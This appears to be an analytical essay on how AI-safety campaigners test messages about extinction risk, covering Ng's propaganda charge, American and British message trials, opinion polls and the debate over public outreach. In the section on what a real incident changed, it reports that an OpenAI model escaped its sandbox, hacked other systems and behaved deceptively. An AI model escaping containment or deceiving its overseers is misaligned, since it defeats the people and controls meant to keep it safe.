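Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, took up the complaint about message testing in a letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He had learned of a large British message test from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, and he expected campaigners to switch to messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

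Ng feared that such messages would produce bad laws. He compared the messages to the oil industry's efforts to make people fear nuclear energy, and he blamed those efforts for millions of deaths from air pollution. He was also promoting a policy while criticizing the method, since he supported a White House proposal to stop individual states from limiting AI development. He wrote with satisfaction that "our community" had beaten back the extinction argument.

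Samoylov mostly meets Ng's own standard. He feared extinction, said so, and asked for a moratorium both before and after his tests, which he used to look for better words for the same demand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* comes closer to what worried Ng, because it suggests that concerns about jobs and surveillance "may be the gateway" through which existential risk reaches legislation. Advocates who care about jobs only as a gateway mislead their audience about their own motives. But many people worry about both jobs and existential risk, and the article also argues that the everyday concerns are connected to losing control of AI.

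The argument about alarming language became more serious in April 2026, when someone attempted to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. Officers had found a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors. In an issue called "The Firebomber", listed on Reletter, Weiss-Blatt wrote that months earlier the suspect had posted in PauseAI's chat group that it was "time to actually act".

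PauseAI had long described itself as non-violent and banned even jokes about violence. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged this in Techdirt in 2024, when she asked for stronger condemnation. Anyone who tells people that a company may kill their children has a reason to make and enforce such rules. However, a suspect's post in a chat group shows only that he spent time there, not which message, if any, moved him to violence. No known evidence connects the attack with Samoylov's surveys.

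The industry also pays to influence opinion. The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes how Silicon Valley backs super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) to minimise restrictions on AI. Committees like these routinely test advertisements on voters. Safety groups have become more professional too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some sponsor social media creators to warn that superintelligence could end civilisation.

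Companies also use fear when it suits them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* that the policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote a memo about the 2028 election likening support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. It is unclear whether OpenAI tested the comparison. In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt (2023) put Altman on her list of doomers whom the media promoted.

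### What counts as propaganda

In their textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion*, Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do in order to further the propagandist's aims. Propaganda doesn't have to be false. They call it "white" when the source is open and the information mostly accurate, and "black" when the source is hidden or the content is a lie. In their account, persuaders try to meet their audience's needs as well as their own.

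The Campaign's work was deliberate and fairly systematic, so much of it would fit the first half of this definition, as would most election campaigns. It is harder to say whether the work served only the Campaign's aims, because Samoylov thought he was trying to save his audience's lives. Ng used the word more narrowly, for people who take a one-sided view of a complex issue to benefit their own organisations at the public's expense. The Campaign was one-sided, but it gained very little money or influence for itself.

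Most people who call something propaganda mean that it deceives, and there is little evidence that the surveys did. The Campaign stated its belief in extinction with more confidence than the evidence allows, but Weiss-Blatt's charges, as summarised, don't include inventing results. The Campaign also hid little. It announced the tests in advance and invited readers to request more findings, though it kept some results, including those of a survey in Taiwan, for paying subscribers.

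The strongest case for the word "propaganda" is that some messages work without engaging people's judgement. Unlike a narrative that explains why AI might escape control, the phrase "Killer AI" on a billboard evokes a feeling without giving readers reasons they can reject. Samoylov couldn't have learned from concern scores whether he had convinced people or only frightened them, because both could produce the same score. To tell the difference, he could have asked respondents to explain the argument in their own words, or shown them a good counterargument and measured how many changed their minds, but the Campaign didn't report doing either.

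## Do extinction messages persuade, and should safety advocates campaign in public?

Message tests since 2023 suggest that warnings of human extinction make people more worried about AI but do little to make them act. Extinction ranks last or nearly last when researchers compare it with job losses, harm to children or damage to the environment. Researchers ran most of these tests before the summer of 2026, when an AI system's escape from a test environment made the warnings easier to believe.

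### Worry and action

Worry is the easier effect to produce. The University of Zurich reported that in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, texts about existential threats strengthened fears of such scenarios. Wilson also found more concern after a single article, but he had only about 100 participants, so the margin of error on his 52% is about 10 points. AI Impacts tested arguments on about 500 people. A campaign also needs to know whether worried people will act.

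Trippenbach and colleagues asked people directly which messages gave them a compelling reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 American adults about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a method related to the conjoint analysis that Samoylov's company sells. Each respondent saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

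In the simplest form of scoring, a message's result is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. The scores only rank the messages against each other, so one would still have come last even if all 18 had prompted people to contact their representatives.

Jobs had the highest average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk did worst. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The Campaign for AI Safety had also found younger people more receptive when it tested "godlike AI" in 2023.

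Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance explains little of the overall ranking. The choice of messages matters more. The mental health theme's average would rise to zero without one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The extinction theme might also have ranked differently with three other messages.

Campaigners wrote the paper to help mobilise the public. They work for the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But Seismic had already built its public work around jobs and relationships, and the paper's result supported that choice.

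### The British trial

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng criticised a "large study" by a British group. He almost certainly meant a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, rather than the American test. Ng wrote that AI warfare and environmental concerns resonated better than extinction, and the American test had no environmental theme. Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, where Ng had found the study, ran an issue about *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* at about the right time, according to Reletter. Ng's remark that job losses and harm to children motivate people fits the American paper better, so he may have drawn on both.

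Social Change Lab had stated its purpose openly in its application on the funding site Manifund. It asked for $52,750 to study why concern about AI rarely turned into protest or membership, and promised evidence that safety campaigners and funders could "use immediately". It planned to present different harms to different groups and compare their willingness to act.

The finished trial had 3,467 British participants. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

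Extinction messages ranked low in both studies, but the results otherwise had little in common. The message about jobs ranked first in America but did only moderately well in Britain, and the top British message wasn't on the American list. Campaigners should therefore put more trust in the low ranking of extinction messages than in either study's top result.

Even the bottom of the ranking needs some caution, because people are poor judges of what will motivate them. In a climate study described by LSE, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent ones did better when the researchers tried messages on 350,000 people. Extinction warnings are urgent, so a method like MaxDiff may underrate them. The British petition is better evidence because it measured behaviour, though signing a petition at the end of a survey takes little effort. Protest turnout doesn't help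 the case for extinction messages either. PauseAI's London march in February 2026, its largest up to then, drew about 300 people.

### What a real incident changed

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction warnings fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

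Nuclear war is a possible counterexample to this theory, since it was also abstract and deadly, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once an AI system has visibly done something alarming.

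Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment. The research firm ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

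Between the rounds, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. The episode is named after the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks, which had sounded like scaremongering in July, now seemed plausible to them.

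Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the incident, then future catastrophe, and finally regulation. It had expected to need present harms as an opening, but hadn't expected to need a real incident. The evidence for this order is weak, because the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and didn't report trying any other order. It also didn't give group sizes or name a client.

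Participants in the first round supported six proposed government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm's recommended list includes government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Advocates who want rules like these may not need to convince anyone that AI threatens extinction. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted a moratorium, which wasn't on the list.

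In early September, the extinction argument reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. This time, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

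An argument can evidently fail to spread for years and then succeed when the right person makes it at the right time. Surveys that compare wordings can't predict that. It is still unclear whether the people who read Coxon's post did anything afterwards. Repeating the American and British tests would show whether extinction now ranks higher.

### How worried is the public?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In another poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

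A figure attributed to Seismic, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, gives the opposite impression. An advocate has cited it to argue that extinction is the wrong theme for building public pressure. The figure is doubtful. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced its survey of more than 10,000 people, doesn't mention any such fall. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cited the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the 67% may well come from somebody else's earlier survey with a different question.

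Even if both numbers are genuine, 36% and 73% measure different things. Seismic surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, while Quinnipiac surveyed only Americans. Quinnipiac's total also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Pollsters usually get much lower figures when they ask people to pick their main worries from a list than when they ask about each worry separately. The difference in subject doesn't help explain the gap, because losing control of AI is a broader fear than extinction and should worry at least as many people.

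Timing explains part of the gap, since Quinnipiac published its poll after the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation. Repeated questions from the same pollster are the best guide to real change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

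The choice of poll also matters a lot. YouGov and Quinnipiac both surveyed Americans at about the same time, but YouGov's liberals, at 61%, were less worried than Quinnipiac's whole sample. Unless moderates worry more than liberals, wording and sampling must account for at least 12 points of difference between the two polls. American concern has probably risen since 2023, mainly among liberals, and the supposed collapse probably comes from comparing surveys that don't match.

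People can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. Those in the five countries Seismic surveyed ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported as its headline finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which the Campaign's supporters would find harder to accept.

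### The dispute over mass outreach

Advocates argued about whether to address the public long before they had most of this evidence. In 2023, a supporter declared the question of mass outreach "over" in *An Update On The Campaign For AI Safety Dot Org* and met objections on two forums.

An Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had spoken to Samoylov and praised the narrative testing found the statement hostile. The commenter wrote that policy and advocacy are complicated, and that well-meaning people could easily damage later efforts. Another advocate of a pause replied that too much analysis could be lethal, because only a few months remained to secure a pause if humanity wanted a 90% chance of survival. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk, a reader called the original claim a fallacy. The reader argued that people can stop what they have started, and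 that even if they can't, they can learn from asking whether it was a good idea.

Those few months passed without a general pause. This weakens the argument that there was no time to find out what works, though it doesn't refute a claim about the odds of survival. Social Change Lab had planned to finish its research within six months of receiving the money.

The cautious side doesn't have much evidence that campaigning has done damage either. Campaigning could plausibly turn AI safety into a single party's cause, and the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's figures has grown from 3 points to 17. But conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, so there is little sign that campaigners have alienated them.

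Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argues that low public awareness holds back regulation. Politicians have little reason to impose costly limits on an industry over a danger few voters have heard of. Waging Nonviolence (2025) published a similar argument from Social Change Lab, which warned that AI was developing faster than public awareness and that it might be too late to act once the risks were fully visible. Social Change Lab also expected the technology industry to lobby as hard as fossil fuel companies have.

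Barten's argument was more convincing when about one American in eight named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. Awareness has since roughly doubled in his group's surveys, and most people now express concern when asked, but a moratorium is still a long way off. Awareness may not be enough, and it may not always be necessary, since ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures by approaching them directly. But publicly supporting a principle is much easier for a politician than voting to halt an industry, which would probably require voters to care more about AI than they do now.

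In 2026 ControlAI and other safety groups were paying social media creators to reach those voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Frame Fellowship gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. The groups were spending money on the message that does worst in tests. This could still be sensible, because people often take their opinions from someone they trust, and neither the American nor the British test was designed to compare messengers. Conservatives in the Engagious groups didn't believe company heads but might believe someone whose videos they have watched for years.

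Payment puts that trust at risk. Viewers who later learn that a safety group sponsored a warning may discount both that warning and future ones, so the groups have practical as well as moral reasons to insist on clear disclosure. In an issue listed on Reletter, Weiss-Blatt argues that studies of AI in the media miss organised creators and influencers.

If safety advocates stayed out of the public debate, others would still try to shape it. In *Persuasion with Precision*, van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used a randomised trial to find which arguments about AI shift British attitudes. The consultancy Teneo published the report, which also includes a survey of 2,004 adults and a poll of 102 members of parliament. According to its subtitle, the report is meant to help with "Winning the AI Argument".

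### The effective message and the sincere one

A campaigner who strictly followed the test results would talk about jobs and children and leave out extinction. Advocates who fear extinction most could then win laws that do little to prevent it. An age limit on chatbots, for example, protects children but doesn't slow the training of a more powerful model. Some advocates therefore want to argue about extinction openly. They see little benefit in emphasizing smaller harms instead of stating their main concern, and they think much would be lost if governments addressed only those harms.

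Trippenbach and colleagues hope the laws will spread. They think public anger about teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but admit that politicians could stop at parental controls. Measures like audits would be a real gain for many safety advocates, but they are far from what Samoylov wanted.

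Seismic's 2025 announcement also raises a question of candour. It discusses relationships, jobs and mental health and never mentions extinction. Four months later, a paper that Seismic staff helped to write presented those everyday concerns as a way to build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The paper was public, so the plan was hardly secret, but someone who saw only the announcement wouldn't have known that reducing catastrophic risk was part of the motive.

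Campaigners can use the evidence without hiding what they fear. Engagious recommends beginning with familiar problems and ending with catastrophe, and participants took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real event. An advocate who believes every step of that argument isn't deceiving anyone by starting with the most familiar one. It would be misleading to drop the last step or exaggerate a present harm so that the message scores better.

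Weiss-Blatt and Ng both welcomed the finding that extinction messages don't mobilise people, but it is awkward for them too, because it makes Samoylov look less like a manipulator. Someone who only wanted to turn the public against AI would have tested messages about jobs and children in 2023.

More people might also have supported Samoylov's demand than his choice of theme suggests. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.
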